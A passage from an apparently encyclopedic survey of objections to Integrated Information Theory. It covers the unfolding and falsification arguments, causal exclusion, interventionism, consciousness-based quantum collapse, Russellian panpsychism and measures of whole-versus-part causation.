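The molecules explain the boiling, but it is much less clear that the Φ-structure explains the report. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on binocular rivalry experiments, in which each eye sees a different picture, such as a cat and a house, and the viewer is conscious of only one at a time. A feedforward network performs this task and reports seeing the cat. In the middle of it is a recurrent network whose structure is, according to IIT, the smell of ham. The recurrent network changes the signals that pass through it, and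 another feedforward network reverses the change. The whole system still reports a cat, though according to IIT the only experience in it is of ham.

Nobody knows which structure would be the smell of ham, and the construction works only if the change is reversible. Still, it is a more awkward case for IIT than an unconscious duplicate, because the conscious part lies directly on the route from input to report, yet the report has nothing to do with what the experience is like.

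IIT's proponents could borrow a reply from Yetter-Chappell's *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment* (2016), although she defends a dualist form of epiphenomenalism. In her view, the paradox appears only if we treat experience as non-physical but still treat subjects and their thinking as physical. If a judgement is itself partly made of experience, a zombie twin doesn't share our judgements, only the brain events that go with them. A proponent of IIT could similarly say that a felt judgement belongs to the same Φ-structure as the pain it is about. The duplicate would then not be mistaken about being conscious, because it would not be judging anything. This may explain how the woman knows she is in pain, but not why she says so, since the duplicate produces the same sentence.

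### False or untestable

Doerig and colleagues use the mismatch between reports and structure to argue that IIT cannot be a scientific theory of consciousness. They make the same argument against recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously when signals from higher visual areas return to lower ones. They call both "causal structure theories" because both make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact.

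Their argument starts from the way experiments on consciousness work. In visual masking, for example, a researcher briefly shows an arrow and then a second shape, which can make the arrow invisible if the timing is right. To find out whether a participant saw the arrow, the researcher has to ask, or rely on some other measure that is known to go with people's answers. The argument has four premises:

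1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on subjective reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

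High integration whenever a participant reports seeing the arrow would seem to support IIT, but an unfolded duplicate would give the same reports with a φ of zero. If proponents accept the duplicate's reports, their theory is false. Doerig and colleagues argue that proponents' only reason to reject them would be that they already believe the theory, and no report could then count against it.

Integration can also be high in a system that behaves as if it were asleep. An engineer could give such a system as much integration as she liked by inserting a highly integrated device and cancelling the device's effect, as in the ham example.

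Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon who replaces a patient's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming nerve signals with the same outgoing signals as the original areas, so the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the patient says that the rain sounds like music. A proponent of IIT has to say that the patient's hearing may have changed or vanished without her being able to tell anyone. The example assumes that these areas can be isolated from the rest of the brain. Doerig and colleagues admit that this may not be possible, but reply that one could unfold the whole brain instead.

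They conclude that a theory should describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it". They think global workspace theory meets this requirement, because a feedforward network could also broadcast information. Each layer would copy the workspace's contents to the next, and other processes could read them at any layer.

### Substituting one system for another

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem is much wider than IIT. They divide the data from an experiment into reports, r, and internal data, i, such as brain scans. The experimenter infers an experience, inf(r), from the reports. The theory predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(i), from the internal data. If inf(r) is not in pred(i), either the inference or the theory is wrong.

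Suppose we substitute another system that gives the same reports but has different internal data, i′, chosen so that pred(i) and pred(i′) have no experience in common. The inferred experience is the same for both systems, and it can't be in both sets, so the prediction doesn't match the inference for at least one of them. If the internal data can always be varied while the reports stay fixed, such a substitution exists for every report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Their argument needs only a weak assumption about the theory, that none of its predictions is compatible with all the others.

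This conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because an inference counts as wrong here if it fails for even one possible system. IIT could be right about both the woman and her machine duplicate if "my palm hurts" were good evidence of pain in her but poor evidence of pain in the duplicate. The proof rules out only reading a report the same way regardless of what produced it.

Theories that tie experience closely to reports have the opposite problem. Suppose that, according to some theory, people experience exactly what they can report. Their reports then determine the theory's prediction, so the two can never disagree and no experiment comparing them can test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or unfalsifiable, and they think this arguably applies to global workspace theory.

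Whether functionalists can avoid both problems is still disputed. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that the required substitutions don't exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories face both problems too. Its argument involves replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, there is a mismatch between the prediction and the unchanged output. If the prediction never changes under such replacements, no detail of the original program matters to it, and the theory is trivial.

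Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, take the breadth of the unfolding argument as a sign that its reasoning must be faulty. Behaviour doesn't settle which algorithm a system uses, any more than it settles the wiring. A program that adds a number to its input and then subtracts it again will give the same output as one that skips both steps. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot, Blockhead, that converses like a person by looking up each reply in a vast table. By the standards of the unfolding argument, no theory could distinguish Blockhead's thinking from ours. Usher and colleagues quote the defenders' reply that the table would also realise a global workspace if we define the workspace functionally. They object that this reply amounts to behaviourism, because the table and the workspace have only their outward behaviour in common. Cognitive scientists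 make progress on which algorithms people use by drawing on more than inputs and outputs.

### Looking inside the brain

Usher and colleagues argue that brain data can test a theory without circularity. If a theory predicts that loops in some visual area are necessary for seeing, a researcher can disrupt them with a magnetic pulse and ask volunteers whether anything looked different. She doesn't need the theory to interpret their answers, which could contradict it.

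Doerig and colleagues don't object to brain measurements, but they treat a magnetic pulse as another input, which a suitable duplicate could also respond to correctly. Such a duplicate is harder to build than it sounds. If a stray voltage flips the lamp's gate in the two-gate loop, the error keeps coming back, while in the unfolded circuit it lasts for one tick. An engineer could add an input that signals the flip to the unfolded circuit, but she would have to do the same for every other possible disturbance. A duplicate that matched the original unit by unit under all of them would have the same transition probability matrix, and so the same Φ-structure. Any duplicate without the integration will therefore differ detectably from the original under some intervention or kind of damage.

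This reply shows that researchers can in principle test whether a system is integrated, but it leaves open whether integration makes the system conscious. In the magnetic pulse experiment, disrupting the loops also disrupts the visual area's function, so a functionalist would expect the same change in the volunteers' reports. To separate the two theories, a researcher would have to change the integration while keeping the function the same, but then the reports would stay the same too.

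### Humans first

Tononi and colleagues say that we should judge IIT by how well it explains and predicts consciousness in "our own experience and our own brain", the one case we are sure of, before we turn to duplicates. If it succeeds there, they can extend it to systems whose reports are harder to interpret. Scientists often work this way, as when geologists calibrate a dating method on rocks of known age and then trust it for other rocks.

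Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, accuse IIT's proponents of using behaviour inconsistently. Proponents infer experience from behaviour when they test the theory on sleeping or anaesthetised people, but set behaviour aside when they call a duplicate unconscious. Hanson and Walker argue that IIT is false if we consistently infer experience from behaviour, and unfalsifiable if we consistently set behaviour aside.

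Usher and colleagues give a principled reason for the change. They trust a report only if nothing suggests that the speaker is hiding something, the mechanisms that connect experience to speech are working, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot fails the last condition. They add that the cerebellum, which is also largely feedforward, has no particular role in human consciousness.

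Kleiner and Hoel object that restricting the evidence to humans would mean ignoring an animal that acts as if it is in pain whenever a theory predicts that it feels nothing. Usher and colleagues' conditions needn't be so strict, since a report could be given some weight if its source partly resembles a human. It is harder to decide which resemblances are relevant. If we count wiring because it matters according to IIT, we assume what we wanted to test. If we count it because of the human evidence, we have to ask how strongly that evidence supports integration over function.

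So far, the evidence doesn't favour integration by much. The best evidence is the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues report that this response spreads widely and varies from place to place when people are awake, but stays local and uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Doctors already use this difference to assess brain-injured patients. IIT inspired the method, but Barrett and colleagues judge the results equally compatible with weaker versions of the theory and arguably with global workspace theory. Doerig and colleagues had already suggested that an awake brain will be highly integrated because this is efficient, whether or not integration is consciousness.

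Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, uses the same economy to defend IIT. In his view, the strongest rebuttal of the unfolding argument is that natural selection would never produce feedforward brains. This explains why we don't find animals with unfolded brains. But if integration and function always occur together in animals, it is harder to tell which of them matters.

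Barrett and colleagues also explain why Φ isn't well defined for a brain. Calculating it requires the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. At the scales on which researchers usually model brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas give no result. Even the simpler measures used in place of Φ can give conflicting results, and in small models the same change often raises one and lowers another. Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether a revision could make the formulas work for brains. They add that even if one did, its supporters would still have to show that no other formula fits the axioms.

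### Experience as evidence

Usher and colleagues also deny that reports are the only evidence of experience. If an alert person looks attentively at a large, clear picture with nothing to mask it, we can reasonably conclude that she sees it without asking her, because we know from our own case that we would. On this view, first-person experience helps to justify relying on reports.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that experience enters science only through measurements of reports, brain activity and the relationship between them, and that private certainty can't substitute for this data. They also argue that if IIT allows what people experience to differ completely from what they report, we can't trust reports about experience. IIT's proponents rely on such reports for their axioms,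 so accepting the theory means giving up the reasons for accepting it.

Proponents can fairly reply that people don't learn they are in pain by hearing themselves say so. But developing a theory of consciousness takes more than having experiences. Someone has to notice that every experience is unified, remember other experiences for comparison, and write down the result for colleagues to check. Herzog and colleagues are right that these steps need to be reliable.

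The suggestion that IIT makes people's reports of experience unreliable goes too far. A petrol gauge can be a good guide to the tank even though someone could build a car in which a clock moves the needle. Similarly, the ham system shows that reports can fail to match experience, but it doesn't show that ours do. However, the gauge is reliable because the needle responds to the petrol, and IIT's proponents still need to explain what makes our reports respond to Φ-structures.

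One of IIT's own predictions makes it difficult to explain reports of experience by integration. According to the theory, disabling silent neurons in the relevant part of the cortex changes a person's experience. Suppose a researcher could do this to neurons that would have stayed silent until the person had finished describing what she saw. No other neuron would receive a different signal, so she would use exactly the same words. IIT therefore implies that, even in an ordinary human brain, experience can change without affecting the report.

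### Hard to test or idle?

Herzog and colleagues argue that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal because it separates consciousness from everything measurable, a result they call "dissociative epiphenomenalism". This argument conflates being hard to test with giving consciousness no causal role, but a theory can have either problem without the other.

The unfolding argument shows that reports alone aren't enough to tell whether integration helped produce them, though it may have. Huxley's steam whistle is the reverse case, since anyone nearby can hear it but it does nothing to drive the locomotive.

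Kleiner and Hoel's comparison with temperature helps to separate the two defects in IIT's case. Physicists can test a theory of how temperature depends on molecules because they can measure the molecules and, separately, measure the temperature with a thermometer. Researchers have no such independent access to experience, because a person's physical state determines both the brain data and the reports. If somebody invented a thermometer for experience, IIT would become testable, and the instrument might even confirm that disabling the silent neurons had changed what the person felt. But she would still have described her experience in the same words, so IIT would still not explain her report.

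## Do the neurons leave anything for consciousness to cause?

The neurons that fire as the woman at the radiator says "my palm hurts" are enough to move her lips, whatever the silent ones contribute to her experience. If so, it is hard to see what is left for the pain to do. Kim's causal exclusion argument turns this worry into a conflict between four claims. In the version that Owen gives in *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, they amount to the following:

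1. Efficacy: her pain causes physical effects, such as the movement of her arm.
2. Closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No systematic overdetermination: the physical effects of mental events do not generally have more causes than they need.
4. Distinctness: her pain is not identical to any physical event.

The movement of her arm is a physical effect, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the firing of certain neurons. Her pain also causes the movement, and it is neither the firing nor any other physical event. The movement therefore has a second cause even though the first was sufficient. The same reasoning applies to everything she does because of how she feels, so her actions would routinely have more causes than necessary, which the third claim denies. The four claims are therefore inconsistent, although any three of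 them are consistent.

As Kim words it, closure means that a physical event with a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that same time. Making pain a link in the chain, so that the neurons cause the pain and the pain moves the arm, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. At the moment she feels the pain, something physical is already enough to move her arm.

IIT guarantees only that an experience has power within the conscious system, so a proponent might give up the claim that the pain moves the arm and say only that one experience affects the next. Mindt explains, in a chapter of *Reducing Uncertainty* (2019) written with Matthew Baxendale, that Kim's argument applies here too. Suppose the pain makes the woman worry that she has burnt herself. The worry depends on a state of her neurons, and once they are in that state she will worry, whatever happened before. The pain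 can therefore produce the worry only by producing the neural state, and earlier neural activity is already enough to produce that state.

The loop of two gates has the same problem. Once each gate has responded to its inputs, the pair seems to have nothing left to do. Baxendale and Mindt conclude that if the argument works, IIT has misidentified experience, because the structure it picks out would have no effects.

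### Why the duplicate is a different problem

The exclusion argument concerns a single brain, with no duplicate. If the woman's pain were the neural firing that moves her arm, the argument would fail, since there would be one cause with two names. But saying that the mental is physical does not by itself refute Barnden's dispensability argument.

The two arguments also differ in scope. A heart depends on its molecules much as pain depends on neurons. If such dependence deprives a thing of its effects, hearts do not pump blood, and only the smallest particles have effects. Many philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with Kim's argument, and a proponent of IIT can reply that consciousness is no worse off than hearts. These responses do not work against Barnden's argument, because it does not imply that hearts lack effects. It applies only to theories, such as IIT, that make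 consciousness depend on how states come about.

### If pain is the structure

Owen distinguishes three versions of IIT by what each takes consciousness to be. In "reductive IIT", an experience is strictly identical to a structure of causal relations, which the theory now calls a Φ-structure. This seems to be the simplest solution, because it denies distinctness without denying closure.

He doubts that it works. One of his reasons is that the woman is directly certain of her pain but not of any causal structure in her brain, so the two must differ. This inference is weak, since someone can be certain that a glass contains water without being certain that it contains H₂O. Another of his reasons, which is harder to answer, is that even if consciousness is a structure of relations between mechanisms, "it is the mechanisms that cause effects".

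The exclusion argument no longer applies only if the pain is identical to whatever is sufficient for the movement, which is the firing of neurons. The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted an identity of this kind, holding that each mental event with a physical effect is itself a particular physical event. Owen points out that no version of IIT can accept this, because all of them deny that consciousness is identical to its physical substrate. Calling the Φ-structure physical doesn't help, because a critic can apply the same argument to the structure and ask what it causes that the firing does not.

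Strict identity also faces what the philosopher Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, calls the intrinsicality problem. Under IIT, a set of units is conscious only if its integrated information is higher than that of any overlapping set, which depends partly on the set's surroundings. But consciousness seems to depend only on how things are within the subject. If it does, it can't be identical to having maximal integrated information, though Mørch argues that the difficulty is not unique to IIT.

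Reductive IIT thus leaves physics unchanged, but it identifies pain with the wrong physical thing to settle whether pain causes anything. It also does not answer the dispensability argument.

### Changing the pain to see what happens

In Owen's "non-reductive IIT", consciousness depends on the Φ-structure but is not identical to it, so there is no difference in experience without a physical difference. The structure explains the experience and lets researchers measure it. This view avoids the problems of strict identity, but it accepts both distinctness and causal closure, so the exclusion argument applies in full.

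A proponent could then drop the third claim and accept that actions have two sufficient causes, as when a ship has two holes, either of which would have sunk it. Owen objects that nobody could tell whether the mental cause was contributing anything. This objection matters more for IIT than for most theories because he reads IIT as requiring consciousness to have discernible effects.

Baxendale and Mindt suggest changing the account of causation instead. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while the other variables stayed fixed. The intervention must override X's usual causes and can affect Y only through X. A barometer does not count as a cause of storms, because pushing its needle down by hand does not bring one on.

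The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argues that pain fails the interventionist's own test for being a cause. Pain may seem to pass, because the woman would leave her hand on the radiator if a drug took her pain away. But the drug works by changing her neurons, and the neurons affect her arm. To test the pain itself, Baumgartner objects, an experimenter would have to hold the neurons fixed, and then the pain could not change.

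Baxendale and Mindt reply that a proper set of variables leaves out anything X depends on non-causally. Otherwise, a cook could not show that hot water sets an egg, because nobody can change the water's temperature while holding the motion of every molecule fixed. Baumgartner answers that relaxing the test this way lets in false causes. For example, if we may leave out air pressure, the barometer seems to cause the storm. Baxendale and Mindt block this by requiring that someone set X from outside the system, so watching the barometer's needle fall is not enough.

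This requirement rules out the barometer as a cause of the weather because we can move its needle without changing the air pressure. But we can't change a pain without changing neurons, so someone who thinks that the neurons move the arm and the pain merely accompanies them will predict the same result from every possible intervention as someone who thinks the pain is a cause. Interventionism justifies calling the pain a cause, as we call temperature a cause, but it gives no evidence against the view that the pain merely accompanies the neurons.

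Owen objects that this solution denies that the mental depends on the physical, and so denies closure too. He seems to misread Baxendale and Mindt, who leave the dependence out of the causal diagram but do not deny it.

In the gate example, cutting the link from B to A and recoding the loop both lower φs to 0, but only cutting the link can stop the lamp from blinking. The link therefore passes the interventionist's test, but whether integration passes depends on how it is lowered. This raises another difficulty for Baxendale and Mindt, who hold that integrated information can serve as a variable because it takes more than one value and a change in it is well defined.

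Interventionism therefore answers only part of the dispensability argument. Under interventionism, the connections in the woman's brain can count as causes of her movement, but it doesn't follow that their integration is also a cause.

The proposal would also require major changes to IIT. Some of the theory's proponents answer Kim with measures on which a whole can have more causal power than its parts. Baxendale and Mindt call this answer circular, because the measures quantify information and yield a conclusion about causes only because the theory defines informational and causal properties as the same thing. Baxendale and Mindt want proponents to give up that definition, identify experience with an informational structure, and investigate separately what the structure causes. They add that the exclusion postulate, which selects one definite set of units as conscious, would need a new justification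 or have to be dropped.

This concession is larger than they suggest, because it removes a premise of IIT's short argument against epiphenomenalism and so leaves open whether consciousness causes anything.

### Giving up closure

Owen prefers "non-physicalist IIT", which denies that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. On this view, the exclusion argument has a false premise, and consciousness can be distinct from the physical and still cause physical effects.

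Owen argues that causal closure is less secure than its popularity suggests because it is unclear what "physical" covers. If the word covers only the smallest particles, there seem to be plain exceptions, such as a heart that moves an oxygen atom to the brain. A defender will say that the heart is made of particles, but Owen replies that their structured combination does the pumping and is not itself a particle. If "physical" also covers large things, he sees no scientific finding that every handshake or signature has a complete physical history that includes no intention.

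Owen also does not think that experiments support causal closure. He argues that scientists who look only for physical causes will find only those, and that scientists are still far from a complete account of the brain. He quotes Christof Koch, one of IIT's proponents, who wrote in 2019 that neuroscientists still had no complete dynamic model of a worm with 302 nerve cells. Owen also borrows an argument from the philosopher E. J. Lowe that if an event always had two necessary causes, one observable and one invisible, observers would wrongly conclude that the observable one was sufficient.

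Lowe's argument shows that observation can't prove closure. But we could also imagine an invisible cause helping to move every billiard ball, and nobody takes that as a reason to think there is one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Owen's objection to overdetermination. Owen rejected a second, mental cause because nobody could tell that it was contributing, and Lowe's invisible cause would be undetectable too.

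Denying closure also raises the pairing problem, which Kim developed from an objection that Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia made to Descartes. Suppose that Smith and Jones always decide to raise their right hands at the same moment. Something must explain why Smith's decision raises Smith's hand and not Jones's. Kim argues that only spatial relations can pair causes with their effects. A non-physical decision has no location, so we can't say that Smith's decision is the one in Smith's head.

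Owen's answer comes from Thomas Aquinas, who held that the soul makes a body's matter into one living body. If consciousness is more fundamental than its physical substrate, and the substrate exists because of consciousness, then Smith's decisions belong with Smith's body before we ask what causes what. This reverses the usual view that consciousness depends on its substrate. When an anaesthetic acts on neurons, consciousness disappears but the neurons remain. Owen could say that they no longer form a single substrate, but then the neurons themselves don't seem to depend on consciousness for their existence.

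So far, this version only allows consciousness to have effects. It doesn't identify which physical events would turn out differently as a result, and it can't rebut the dispensability argument until it does.

### Integrated information and quantum collapse

Some theorists have tried to specify what would turn out differently. In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes a system, and it may assign a particle several positions at once, which physicists call a superposition. Left alone, the wave function changes smoothly and deterministically. But measuring the particle's position gives a single result. On the standard picture, the wave function collapses to that result at random, with probabilities calculated from the wave function using the Born rule. The standard picture does not define what counts as a measurement.

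The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961 that consciousness collapses the wave function. Critics often object that "conscious" is too vague a word for a law of physics, and IIT offers a way to make it precise. Kremnizer and Ranchin linked collapse to integrated information in 2015. Chalmers and McQueen developed the idea further in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse.

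Chalmers and McQueen observe that many physicists reject Wigner's view because it is dualist, while many philosophers reject dualism because standard physics leaves no room for a non-physical mind to affect anything. Collapse seems to provide that room, so the two objections cancel out. The view also doesn't have to be dualist. Chalmers and McQueen describe a materialist version in which consciousness is the property of having integrated information above a certain threshold, and this property causes collapse under a new fundamental law. On either version, the neurons alone would no longer determine what happens, so there would be something left for the pain to cause.

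In the simplest model, consciousness can never be in a superposition, so any mixture of conscious and unconscious states collapses immediately. This model fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing, and Chalmers and McQueen regard this objection as conclusive. If a system starts out unconscious, the probability of finding it conscious after a short time *t* grows roughly as *t*². With *n* evenly spaced collapses, each interval contributes about (*t*/*n*)², and the total is about *t*²/*n*. As the collapses become continuous, the probability falls to zero, so a sleeper would never wake up.

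Their more complex model therefore lets superpositions of conscious states exist for a while and collapse gradually. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) takes a similar approach and notes that the collapse would have to be too fast for people to notice.

Choosing what should trigger the collapse is also difficult. If the trigger is a difference in Φ, some superpositions will never collapse. *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) considers someone watching a screen that is in a superposition of two displays. If the two resulting experiences have the same Φ, the model leaves the viewer in a superposition of both. To prevent this, the collapse would have to depend on what the experiences are like, which IIT's structures could in principle specify. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) tests this approach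 on a feedback dyad, a pair of units much like gates A and B. Even in this small system, the number of terms in the equations grows rapidly when the rate of collapse depends on how different the experiences are. The same would happen with any theory that distinguishes experiences by their rich internal organisation.

These models are attractive because experiments could refute them. Different theories of consciousness predict collapse in different systems, so an experimenter could in principle put an integrated system into a superposition inside a quantum computer and measure how long the superposition lasts. Chalmers and McQueen think that quantum computing may already rule out some simple versions of the models. A positive result would show that integrated information has an effect of its own, but it would not show that integrated information is experience.

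If the model were confirmed, it would also partly answer the dispensability argument. If someone disconnected the two gates and set them by hand, φs would be zero, and a superposition of their states should last longer than in the intact loop. So what happens next would depend on integration. But once a collapse has left the neurons in a definite state, that state will have the same effects however it arose.

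The models also limit what consciousness can cause. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome comes from the wave function, not from how anything feels. The woman's pain might help make her hand either definitely move or definitely stay, but it would not make moving any more likely. This is very different from what people mean when they say she took her hand away because it hurt.

### What physics leaves out

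Another approach leaves physics unchanged. Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how things behave and relate to one another, but not what they are like in themselves. Physicists can say that electrons repel one another without saying what does the repelling. Russellian panpsychists suggest that a very simple kind of consciousness does. They reason that relations must hold between things, and that experience is the only thing whose inner nature we know.

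Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, explains how Russellian panpsychism would avoid the exclusion problem. On this view, physical causes remain sufficient for their effects, so causal closure holds. But physical causes couldn't exist without an inner nature, and that nature is experience, so consciousness doesn't compete with them as a separate cause.

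The view has a well-known difficulty, the combination problem, which is to explain how the tiny experiences of particles could add up to a person's. Mørch thinks IIT could help because it gives a condition for when combination occurs, which is that a whole has more integrated information than its parts or any larger system containing it. The exclusion postulate would also prevent competition between levels, because once the whole is conscious, its parts no longer have experiences of their own. The whole's experience is then the only candidate for the inner nature of what the brain does.

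The two theories nevertheless conflict. IIT selects the scale at which integrated information is highest. Suppose that for a brain this is the scale of neurons. Then nothing below that scale affects the experience, and a brain of silicon neurons that work in the same way as ours would have exactly the same experience. But silicon and carbon atoms behave differently. For a Russellian panpsychist, a difference in behaviour under the same laws requires a difference in inner nature, and so in experience. That difference can't lie in the whole experience, which is the same in both brains, or in the atoms, which have no experiences under the exclusion postulate.

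Dropping the exclusion postulate would resolve the conflict but make almost everything conscious, including nations, the internet and a brain minus any one of its neurons. IIT would also lose its explanation of anaesthesia, on which a person loses consciousness when the integrated information of the brain area falls below that of its own parts. Calculating only at the scale of particles would be no better, because experience seems much coarser, with its shortest distinguishable moments lasting milliseconds rather than nanoseconds. Small groups of neurons or even single molecules might also then have more integrated information than the brain, leaving thousands or billions of separate minds in one head.

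In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, an earlier draft of the paper, Mørch describes two milder repairs. One is to forbid overlapping experiences only within the same scale, so that atoms could have their own experiences inside a conscious brain. But then a patch of perfectly uniform green in someone's experience might consist of tiny experiences that are not green. Many panpsychists could not accept this, because they hold that an experience is just as it appears.

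Her other repair lets the fine detail of a brain affect the quality of an experience but not its structure. A person with silicon neurons would see tomatoes and grass in colours we can't imagine, but the two colours would differ as much as red and green do for us. Mørch slightly prefers this repair, though she admits it assumes a mysterious link between microscopic structure and quality.

A more basic disagreement remains under either repair. Russellian panpsychists usually think that something with a nature of its own underlies causal powers, but Tononi and colleagues deny this.

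It is also doubtful how much of a causal role the view gives the woman's pain. Chess pieces have to be made of something, but the course of a game doesn't depend on whether they are ivory or wood. Similarly, physical causes may need some inner nature, but it may not matter which one. Mørch would answer that, given the laws, how a thing behaves depends on its inner nature. Even so, someone could explain the arm's movement in physical terms without mentioning what that nature was like.

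Russellian panpsychism offers an answer to the dispensability argument because it places consciousness in the neurons' states themselves, not in how those states came about. If the state of the neurons moves the arm, so does the experience that underlies that state. But adding IIT weakens this answer, since a single experience spanning many neurons then exists only while they are integrated. If someone loaded the same states into disconnected units, the arm would still move without that single experience, and only separate fragments of experience would underlie the states.

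Negro (2024), in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, interprets IIT as a form of emergentism that is incompatible with panpsychism. Emergentists hold that a suitably organised whole can have properties that its parts lack. To answer Kim, they would also have to show that the whole has causal power that its parts lack.

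## Can a whole be a stronger cause than its parts?

IIT's proponents have tried to show by calculation that a whole can have causal power that its parts lack. They are arguing against causal reductionism, the view that once we know what caused each neuron to fire or stay silent, there is nothing left for groups of neurons to cause. In *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, Grasso and Albantakis (2021) argue that this view is appealing because people confuse prediction with causation. They accept that someone who knew every neuron's rule and present state could predict whatever the brain does next, chance aside, but deny that this makes single neurons the only causes.

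### Two rows of dominoes

Tononi and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting an event and causing it with two identical rows of dominoes, which a single event sets off together. When the third domino on the left falls, an observer can predict that the fourth domino in each row will fall. But the third domino on the left knocks over only the fourth in its own row. If someone had held up that third domino, the right-hand row would have kept falling.

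So one event can reliably predict another without causing it. The example does not show that a whole causes anything, since nobody thinks that the two rows jointly do more than each does separately. The neurons that move the woman's arm also differ from dominoes in a neighbouring row, because they lie on the route to her arm and disabling them would stop the movement. An epiphenomenalist could even say that her pain is like a domino in the neighbouring row, because it reliably predicts the movement but does not produce it.

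Kim's exclusion argument assumes that the neurons are sufficient causes, not merely that they let us predict what will happen, so it doesn't depend on confusing causation with prediction either.

### A frog with two neurons

Grasso and Albantakis use simulated frogs as a case in which several units together cause something. The frogs eat two kinds of small bug, left-bugs and right-bugs, by jumping left or right. Super-bugs, each made of a left-bug and a right-bug joined at the tail, eat frogs. To escape, a frog has to use both of its motors to jump over the super-bug.

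One species has three central neurons, one for each kind of bug. Another has only two, a left-bug neuron and a right-bug neuron, and a super-bug sets off both, which together fire both motors. If only single neurons have causes, the super-bug as a whole causes a neuron to fire in the first species but causes nothing in the second. Grasso and Albantakis find this absurd, because both species detect super-bugs and escape from them.

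Grasso and Albantakis compare the two-neuron frog with a pair of half-frogs, each with a single central neuron, that happen to be side by side in front of a super-bug. One jumps left, the other jumps right, and both escape by luck. They argue that a reductionist can't distinguish this pair from the two-neuron frog. Their own analysis can, because treating the neurons as independent changes the probabilities in the frog but not in the pair.

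Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, replies that this misdescribes reductionism. Reductionists count the basic units together with their actual interactions, and they have never held that every effect must have a single unit as its cause. The frog's wiring differs from that of the half-frogs, so a full description at the smallest scale already distinguishes them. The example refutes anyone who lists neurons one by one and ignores how they combine, but Kim's argument doesn't require leaving out those interactions.

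### Two switches and a lamp

The analysis of the frogs uses a measure that *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) developed for actual causes. An actual cause is whatever brought about a particular event that occurred. For example, a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on exactly when the two switches are in the same position. Both switches are now up, so the lamp is on.

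The first step is to ask how far an event raises the probability of what followed:

ρ = log₂ [ P(lamp on | event) / P(lamp on) ]

Of the four possible settings of the switches, two light the lamp, so P(lamp on) is ½. If the event is just that the lower switch is up, the calculation treats the upper switch as equally likely to be up or down, so the probability that the lamp is on is still ½, and ρ is zero. The same is true if the event is just that the upper switch is up. If the event is that both switches are up, the lamp is certain to be on, and ρ is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

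The second step is to split the event into independent parts and see how much of ρ is lost under the split that loses the least. This loss is the causal strength, α. Here any split brings the probability back to ½, so α is 1 bit. Working backwards from the lamp to the switches also gives 1 bit. On this measure, the two switch positions together cause the lamp to be on, and neither does so alone.

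Finally, an exclusion rule allows each event only one cause, the candidate with the highest α. The result depends on the wiring, even when both switches are up and the lamp is on in every case:

| The lamp is on when | Cause of its being on | α in bits |
|---|---|---|
| both switches are up | both positions together | 2 |
| the positions match | both positions together | 1 |
| at least one switch is up | one position or the other, undetermined | 0.415 |

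When the positions have to match, neither switch alone counts as a cause, because the measure averages over both positions of the other switch. By an ordinary test, the lower switch did make a difference, since moving it while the upper switch was up would have turned the lamp off. Albantakis and colleagues also allow an analyst to treat some conditions as fixed. If we fix the upper switch in the up position, the lower one becomes a cause by itself, with an α of 1 bit. Whether the lamp has a joint cause therefore depends partly on what we hold fixed.

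Joint causation also differs from integration. Nothing travels from the lamp back to the switches, so the staircase circuit has a φs of zero, yet it has a joint cause. In the loop of gates A and B, with the outside switch at 0, each gate copies the other. Their next state as a pair has no cause beyond the separate causes of its two halves, although φs is 2 ibits. Tononi and colleagues expect the more conscious of two entities typically to be the stronger cause, because both measures rest on the same postulates. These small circuits show that this isn't guaranteed, but they don't rule out such a tendency in brains.

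### A mouse in eight boxes

A whole might also be a stronger cause in the sense that a coarse description of a system captures its causal workings better than a detailed one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, calls this causal emergence. One way to measure it is effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much, on average, the chosen state reveals about the next one:

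EI = the average over all states s of Σ P(e | s) × log₂ [ P(e | s) / P(e) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state e, and P(e) is the overall probability of e when all starting states are equally likely. According to *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), this equals determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to a particular next state. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same next state, so the current state gives little information about the previous one.

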